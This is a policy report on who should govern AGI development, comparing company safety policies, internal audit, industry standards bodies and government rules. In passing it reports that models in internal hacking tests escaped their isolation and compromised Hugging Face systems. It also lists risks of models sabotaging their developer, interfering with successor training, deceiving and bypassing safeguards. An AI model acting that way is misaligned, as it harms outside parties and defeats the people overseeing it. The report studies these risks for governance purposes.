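# Who should govern AGI development: company self-governance, outside oversight and what makes rules binding

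## Who governs AGI development today, and the terms of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. They are among the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they work mostly under rules they wrote themselves. The dispute over AGI governance is about who should make the main decisions in this work and what should make the decision-makers keep their commitments. Some people would leave both matters largely to the developers. Others want independent auditors and public regulators with legal powers, and still others want the work to be under joint or public control.

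There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions differ even within one company. OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A model could arguably meet the first description and fail the second. The companies' detailed rules therefore tend to rely on narrower thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model that could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost, and Anthropic itself determines when a model has crossed it.

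### Why developers describe AGI as a public risk

Anthropic has warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The company's published rules on severe risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), list several ways such harm could happen. A model might help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It might sabotage the organisation that relies on it, for instance by interfering with the training of its successors. Or it might automate AI research, which would speed up progress and bring the other dangers sooner. Most of the people exposed to these risks have no contract with the developer and no vote in its decisions.

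A much smaller failure of this kind has already affected another company. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Competition makes the problem harder. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Anthropic shares this worry in its 2026 policy but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", so it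 declines to commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

Neither company defends self-governance as permanent. Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. OpenAI has urged governments to "act urgently to establish democratic governance for frontier AI". Much of the argument is about what should bind the companies until outside governance is in place.

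### From the 2018 Charter to the 2026 accord

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018). For the next five years, AGI development was governed mostly by documents of this kind. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined on 12 September. The companies promised to test products internally and externally before release, invest in security and share information about risks (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023).

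A week later Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first safety policy in the sense used here, meaning a developer's own published rules on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and the Emirati firm G42, agreed to publish such policies. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR. That year, California and New York passed the first laws aimed at frontier developers, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the EU published a code of practice that spells out the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,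 describe the companies' policies as a foundation for the rules in all three places.

The latest step is an accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the leaders of six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

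### The decisions and who takes them

Governing AGI development means governing a few decisions: whether to start a training run, use a model inside the company, release it, or pause, and how to respond when something goes wrong. The developer makes the final decision on nearly all of these.

Training creates the capabilities that everyone must manage afterwards, and a developer in the United States or Europe needs no licence to begin it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, make what the company calls "the ultimate determination" on development and deployment plans. They base this decision on a Risk Report, an assessment that Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing the company, receive the report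 after the two executives have approved it. The board and the trust must approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes a stricter practice for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those industries would be difficult.

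A model's use inside the company is harder for outsiders to see. Staff can use a model on the developer's own code and research well before any customer has access to it. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in use internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

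Releasing a model involves more people. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In August 2026 leading companies also agreed to a voluntary framework under which US government officials can review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot check which models it covers or at what thresholds.

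After an incident, the developer usually holds most of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In September 2026 it disclosed six further incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but outsiders still depend largely on the company to notice and describe what happened.

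The public debate is most often about whether to pause, and the companies themselves decided on the recent pauses. OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In October, the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described its stronger containment and the resumption of frontier training. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

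OpenAI gave up time on its biggest run, and Anthropic is holding back products it could sell. These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without an order from outside, but the company that stops also chooses when to start again. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the notes to an April revision of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Some companies have gone further, at least in writing. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve published policies, and for halting development in eight.

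### The instruments, from loosest to tightest

The force of a promise to pause depends a good deal on whether it appears in a blog post or a statute. The main instruments are roughly as follows.

- Stated principle: a declared aim or value whose breach nobody can establish, or which has no set consequence. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI is an example, since it depends on whether the rival is "value-aligned" and leaves the specifics to later agreements.
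- Safety policy: a developer's own published rules on severe risks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and its board can approve changes after consulting the trust.
- Pledge by several companies: a common promise, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024.
- Agreement with a public authority: terms on which a developer gives officials access or information. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements of this kind in May 2026, allowing the US government to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
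- Corporate charter: the legal documents that set up a company and fix its purpose and the powers of those who run it. They can make it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Legal structure can also limit profit, as with the cap on shareholders' returns that the company describes in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, despite its name, is a statement of principles.
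- Statute: a duty that a legislature imposes. Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it.
- Regulator's order: an instruction to a particular company, with legal force. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

The order is only approximate. A precise safety policy may constrain a company more than a vague statute, and a corporate charter does little if the people it empowers never act. A promise can also move from one instrument to another, as when a legislature turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, so it matters which document a company puts a promise in. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness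 Framework for practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

### Who decides, and what binds them

People who argue over self-governance often conflate two questions. The first is whether the developer alone or a wider group makes a decision. Multi-stakeholder oversight gives parties other than the developer, such as governments, auditors, civil society or the public, a defined role. The second is whether anything binds whoever decides. In this report, a rule is binding if others can detect a breach and the breach carries a consequence that the company cannot waive by itself.

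Detecting a broken rule depends on verification, which means checking a company's claims against evidence that the company does not solely control. One method is a third-party audit, in which an outside organisation assesses a developer against a stated standard. Consequences depend on enforcement, which means someone must be able to penalise or issue orders to a company that has broken the rule. Where enforcement runs through the courts, that person also needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

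The answers to the two questions can combine in any way, as these examples show.

| | A binding rule applies | No binding rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| One company decides | A licensed nuclear operator | Anthropic's pause on general releases |
| Several parties decide | Urenco, a uranium enrichment company under the joint supervision of three governments | The Seoul commitments |

A nuclear operator is a single company whose own staff run the reactor from hour to hour, yet it is among the businesses most tightly bound by outside rules. Peach Bottom's owner could not restart the plant until the regulator agreed, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. Who makes the decisions is therefore a separate question from how tightly rules bind the decision-maker. The two are not wholly independent, though, because a regulator with the power to close a plant holds part of the decision itself.

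The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains a strong central promise by sixteen companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards suffice. The companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, perhaps a good deal of it, but the other signatories could not make it stop.

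Urenco is an example of shared control with firm rules. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands supervise the company under a 1970 treaty, and international inspectors check that its material is not used in weapons. Anthropic's pause is in the opposite corner of the table. It may well be the right decision, and it may last, but whether it continues depends on the judgement of the people who announced it.

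Adding parties to a decision can even weaken the constraint on a developer if those parties come to depend on the developer. An overseer that serves the interests of those it oversees is usually called captured. An auditor that relies on a few AI companies for its income is at risk of capture, as is a public agency that hopes to buy their models or wants them to outpace a foreign rival.

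## The case for leaving governance to the developer

Supporters of self-governance argue that even an honest and capable regulator would, for now, govern AI development worse than the developers can, so their case does not depend on outside overseers being captured. In its strongest form the argument has five premises, and different people hold different parts of it.

1. Developers know their systems best. President Trump made roughly this point after signing the September 2026 accord. He told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. There is also a practical side to it. An external auditor may lack context that the staff have, and a company may not want to show its unfinished research to strangers, as Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense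 against risks from AI*, points out.

2. Companies can revise their rules in weeks, while legislatures take years. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with private sector commitments* (2023), a think tank's welcome for that year's White House pledges, gave this as the main advantage of "soft law", meaning rules without legal force. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Frontier developers, by contrast, were bringing out a major model roughly every 110 days, by a 2024 estimate that Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite.

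3. Early law may fix the wrong rules in place. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models at all, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Numerical thresholds age quickly too. A US executive order of 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any existing model had used, as Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, and a fixed number soon covers models that its drafters never had in mind. A president can withdraw an executive order in a day, as Trump did with this one, but only a legislature can amend a statute.

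4. A careful company at the frontier sets norms that others copy. Anthropic made this argument for the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, so anyone at Anthropic who wanted a bigger model had a reason to solve the safety problems first. If other frontier developers adopted the same standard, Anthropic hoped, they would compete to solve those problems as well, in a "race to the top". The argument needs the careful company to stay near the frontier, since rivals have little reason to copy a laggard.

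5. Reputation and customers punish carelessness. The accord's signatories promised to develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it more briefly at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu reported the remark). Large sums can depend on that trust. Schuett points out that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or about $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

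### How much the argument claims

These premises can support a weak claim, that developers' own rules are the best available for now, or a strong one, that those rules suffice and law would add too little to justify its burdens. The premises about slow legislatures and early mistakes fit the weak claim better, because both weaken once people understand the technology well enough to write durable rules.

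The Trump administration comes closest to the strong claim. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and he continues to oppose federal legislation (Duball). His adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished once the accord was signed, according to Basu. Yet the administration still gives the state some role. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse the models, and the voluntary federal review of frontier models originated in a presidential order of June 2026 (Liu, 2026). But prosecuting misusers does little about a developer's own decision to train or release a model, so the administration relies almost entirely on the companies to govern that decision.

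The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally dislikes regulation, is guarded in its support for self-governance. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A few days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londono had accepted that a federal statute could help both consumers and industry if it set one rule for the country and overrode state laws. Londono objects there to a patchwork of state rules, calling it costly and confusing. By November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono was recommending light-touch legislation to address the core concerns.

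In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026), another Cato writer, would limit new governance to clear market failures affecting AI research and adoption, and to cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important work. This is a presumption against regulation that allows exceptions. Economists ordinarily count harm to people outside a transaction as a market failure, so someone could accept a test of this kind and still favour rules on severe risks.

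The developers mostly make the weak claim. The accord they signed states that over time "it may make sense to codify" its measures in law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord a start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. Amodei had already said in November 2023 that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it.

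Someone can also accept that technology outpaces legislation without concluding that each company should govern itself. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, takes this position. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) recommends industry self-regulation through an independent body, with common standards and a way to check companies' conduct against their promises. Advertising and financial reporting have long had similar arrangements. If such a body can move as fast as a company, the speed argument counts only against legislation.

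### The company as judge in its own case

The main objection is that a self-governing developer decides whether it has met its own standard. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, complains that the accord leaves companies "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight" (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Schuett argues that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The same people often build and test a model, and they may play down a worrying result without realizing it.

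Defenders can reply that a company is many people, and that it can separate those who want to release a model from those who check whether it is ready. Banks and other large firms do this with a scheme called the three lines of defence. Its origins are obscure, but it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett sets out how an AI company could do the same:

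1. The operating teams build the product and manage its risks. In an AI company these are the researchers and product managers, and final responsibility lies with the executive in charge of research or product development. They test the model, fit safeguards and report on the results.
2. The risk function helps the operating teams and also challenges them. It includes risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, usually under a chief risk officer. It has expertise that the researchers may lack, but it is still part of management.
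3. Internal audit checks the work of both groups. It is independent of management and reports directly to the board of directors, usually to the board's audit committee. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

The board sits above all three and can replace the chief executive. It needs internal audit because most of its members work part-time and would otherwise learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

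Suppose a developer's policy forbids the release of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless safeguards block that help. The research team tests a new model, finds that it gives some help, adds a filter and reports that the filter stops nearly all the dangerous answers. The risk team asks how the researchers tested the filter, learns that nobody tried to defeat it by training the model further, and asks for another test. But a rival is about to launch, and the executives overrule the risk team.

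Internal audit checks whether the team ran every test that the policy requires, whether the people who judged the results had also built the model, and who overruled the risk function and why. It does not need to repeat the biological tests to do this. It reports its findings to the audit committee. The board can then delay the release until someone runs the missing test, or let it go ahead knowing that the test was not run.

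Schuett imagines something similar for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 after six months of safety work. An internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments, and fixing them could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. This is conjecture, but it gives an idea of how much an audit might delay a release. Companies could reduce the delay by auditing their procedures between launches. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, which directly hold up releases and soon go out of date, with audits of governance, which cover release gates, escalation and the power to override. They rate governance audits as cheaper and longer-lasting.

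It is unclear how well the scheme works. Schuett found no high-quality study, in any industry, of whether the three lines reduce risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better, but some of it rests on perceptions. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Critics of the model point out that risk staff can adopt the attitudes of the profit-makers they work beside, and may see only what the profit-makers choose to show them. Senior managers also find informal ways to influence internal auditors, a form of capture inside the company.

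AI companies have been slow to try it. Schuett (2023) found no sign that frontier developers had set up internal audit for their AI risks, and two years later Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered the companies' governance. The 2026 accord comes close to this arrangement. It requires controls on each AI model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The six signatories have agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

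Even good internal audit would not make a safety policy binding. It makes breaches easier to detect, but the board can still excuse them and the company can still rewrite the policy. Schuett, who has done more than most to promote internal audit for AI, thinks that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary.

### The evidence each premise needs

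The premise about expertise is stronger if capable outsiders with good access mostly miss what the staff already know, and weaker if they keep finding faults that the staff missed. Management may also ignore what the staff know. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball. If so, the company had the knowledge that the premise assumes, but this did not prevent the breach.

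The evidence that companies can set rules faster than governments is mixed. The accord's signatories are due to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, four months after signing, though Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. California's SB 53 went from bill to law in only about nine months. Speed also helps only if companies use it to improve their rules, and past revisions to their safety policies can show whether they do.

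One worry about legislating early is that the law may soon be out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that the legislative proposals in a December 2024 report by a House task force are already "rendered obsolete". This gives the worry some support, but Congress never enacted the proposals, so they don't show how laws age once in force. The worry also applies more to a statute that fixes a technical test than to one like SB 53, which makes a company write and follow its own policy and so leaves most of the detail open to change.

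Anthropic's premise needs evidence that rivals imitate its safety framework, particularly the costly parts. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all produced their own frameworks by February 2025. But these companies had promised governments at Seoul that they would publish such documents, so it is hard to tell how much of this was imitation. A rival that gave up revenue to match a stricter competitor would be much better evidence. Anthropic later became reluctant to commit to costly measures on its own, which suggests that it does not count on rivals doing this.

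The premise about reputation holds only if customers and investors leave after a safety failure that harms someone else. Bard's mistakes were publicly visible faults in a product that Google was trying to sell. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. Its valuation might have been higher without the breach, but any punishment from the market left the company with plenty of money to continue. Customers also cannot punish failures they never hear about, so this premise depends on disclosure too.

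The reply about separating roles inside the company has no good public test case. The most useful one would be a case in which internal auditors' findings led the board to stop a release that management wanted.

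## The case for independent auditors and binding public rules

A developer that works under its own safety policy writes the rules, judges whether it has kept them and decides what happens if it has not, all while competing with other companies for revenue. People who want outside oversight agree that one company should not do all three of these things, but differ on which to take away and whom to give them to.

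Independent testing alone may not achieve much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes agreed ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling outsiders about a failed test, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without that duty, a company can receive a damning report and release the model anyway.

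There are three main proposals. California's approach leaves companies to write the rules and has the state check them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would give both jobs to a new industry-funded standards body. A coalition of advocacy groups wants the government to set the standards itself.

### Trust but verify

California's "trust but verify" approach takes its name from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 put it into law. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach and explain how to carry it out. In their account, companies design their own risk management, carry it out and disclose the evidence behind it, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims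 about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

The argument for this division starts from what Singer and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues propose a law that produces evidence for later laws.

A law meant to stop models from breaking out of their test environments can be useful even if its drafters don't know which containment measures work. If they required one particular measure, they might well pick badly, but they could require every developer to publish its measures, follow them and report serious failures. After a year or two, officials could compare the measures with the failures and write a stricter rule.

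The obvious weakness of California's SB 53 is that a company that promises little can easily comply. Singer and colleagues say the state's early choices will shape how it manages risk for years, including how much detail it demands in companies' frameworks, which companies the law covers and how officials sort incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They regard SB 53 as a first step, which has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

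The approach also depends on small, informative failures happening before catastrophic ones. That has been the case so far with hacking, where models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without causing a catastrophe. But with biological weapons, the first clear evidence that a safeguard was too weak could be an outbreak.

### A standards body on the model of FINRA

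Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. By law, brokerages that deal with the public must belong to it. The industry helps write FINRA's rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews them and generally has to approve them before they take effect. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected breaches. FINRA can fine or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and the firm can appeal to the SEC.

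Compulsory membership makes FINRA's rules enforceable. A brokerage cannot escape a fine by resigning, because it would lose the right to deal with the public. According to an article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight separate a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation.

Thomas (2026) proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google published its own version in June. Hassabis brought the idea to a much wider audience on 14 July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body he proposed would choose benchmarks, and any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

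At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", developers could deploy a frontier model in the US market only if it passed them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

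Developers would help design the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually write its own and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions may train its model to answer them, even unintentionally. The industry would provide most of the money, since the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power. To balance this, independent members would hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

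Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and that even David Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. The plan may appeal to companies partly because it would make oversight more predictable. In June the Trump administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. The federal government can already stop a frontier model in some circumstances, but companies cannot easily tell when it will.

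In his essay, Hassabis gives no date for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing and does not specify who would judge whether the tests had proved effective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw practical reasons for starting with volunteers, but criticised the plan for being voluntary and said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the body's standards.

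By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing setting up such a body. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to Li Jia in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.

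Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up a standards body on their own, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not set out its enforcement powers, and they had not decided who would have to join or whether it would run tests itself. Li reports that they did not expect its first assessments to cover Meta.

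The planned authority therefore resembles FINRA mainly in its name and its list of tasks. It would have no public agency backing it, and nothing in the September plans would stop a developer from leaving after an unwelcome ruling. Under the White House accord, the signatories are to hire auditors by 31 December, so some may choose an auditor before there is a body to certify it.

### What FINRA's own record suggests

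Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has complained that its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify, though its count is open to dispute because litigators have their own reasons to criticise brokers and their regulator. Both criticisms, which Kahn recounts, suggest that a body with strong legal powers may still be reluctant to use them on the companies that fund it.

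Smaller competitors fear instead that such a body will be hard on them. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". Both criticisms could be true, since a body could be lenient towards its founders and still set testing requirements that only large companies can afford.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and two other policy experts try to address the problem of industry funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare such funding with the credit-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public members'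 interests can shift over time.

Nguyen and colleagues would split the work. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for writing the standards. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Any agreement would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one while keeping up the other. This seems a better protection than a balanced board, but it needs a funder outside the AI industry, and they do not name one.

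### Standards set by government

The clearest demand for government standards came in a letter to US Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the talks. The signatories were Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies," to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.

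The signatories further demanded that audits be independent and compulsory, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also wanted federal standards to be a minimum, so that states could add stricter rules. Londono at the Cato Institute, by contrast, would have a federal statute override state laws. The letter cites that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that companies cannot set the rules for their own products. It does not specify what the standards should contain or which agency should write them.

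Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who criticised the White House accord, argued with Blair Levin in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024) that safety begins with enforceable standards that apply to everyone. Without them, they argued, some companies would cut corners for profit and the rest of society would bear the consequences. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) evaluates efforts to regulate frontier AI and the need to make AI labs decide in the public interest.

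Uniform standards would also address Anthropic's reason for not adopting some burdensome measures alone, which is that less careful rivals would then take the lead. If the law required the same measures of every company in the market, a careful company would no longer fall behind by adopting them. A voluntary standards body cannot provide this protection, since the company most inclined to skip precautions is also the least likely to join.

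Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for more than the letter does. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, that could block AI model releases from the day it opens. Other supporters of a federal law are more cautious about requiring approval before each release. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, look for a path between strict approval and self-regulation, and want civil society and the people AI affects to have a say in the rules.

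### Who writes, who pays and who can say no

The proposals compare as follows.

| | Who writes the standard | Who pays the checker | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust but verify, as in SB 53 | Each company, on subjects that the law lays down | The state, for its own checks | The company; the state can seek a fine |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal oversight | Mostly the AI industry | The company at first; later the body, by failing a model |
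| Government standards | The government | Left open in the coalition's letter | Left open in the letter; a federal agency in Amodei's version |

"Trust but verify" handles funding best but is weakest on stopping a release. Hassabis's plan, at least in its later stage, is strong on stopping releases but weak on funding, since the companies would largely fund the body that could keep their products off the market. A public agency could in principle do well on both, but only if a legislature gives it a budget and the power to block releases, and the letter mentions neither.

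A power over releases also gives limited protection against harm that occurs before release. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal tests, so a review 30 days before launch might have come too late to prevent it. The coalition partly addresses this by asking for examination before both internal and external deployment. None of these proposals would require a licence to begin training, although Hassabis's coordinated slowdown could extend to that decision.

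Geography also limits them. A rule for the US market would apply to any foreign company that wanted American customers. But Kahn points out that it would not cover a model that another government built for its own military, and such a model could endanger people everywhere.

### Do governments know enough?

Governments now have some of the expertise that critics say they lack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, has evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release since 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These evaluations show that public officials can do some of this work when companies give them access. How much outsiders can find out depends heavily on how much access they get.

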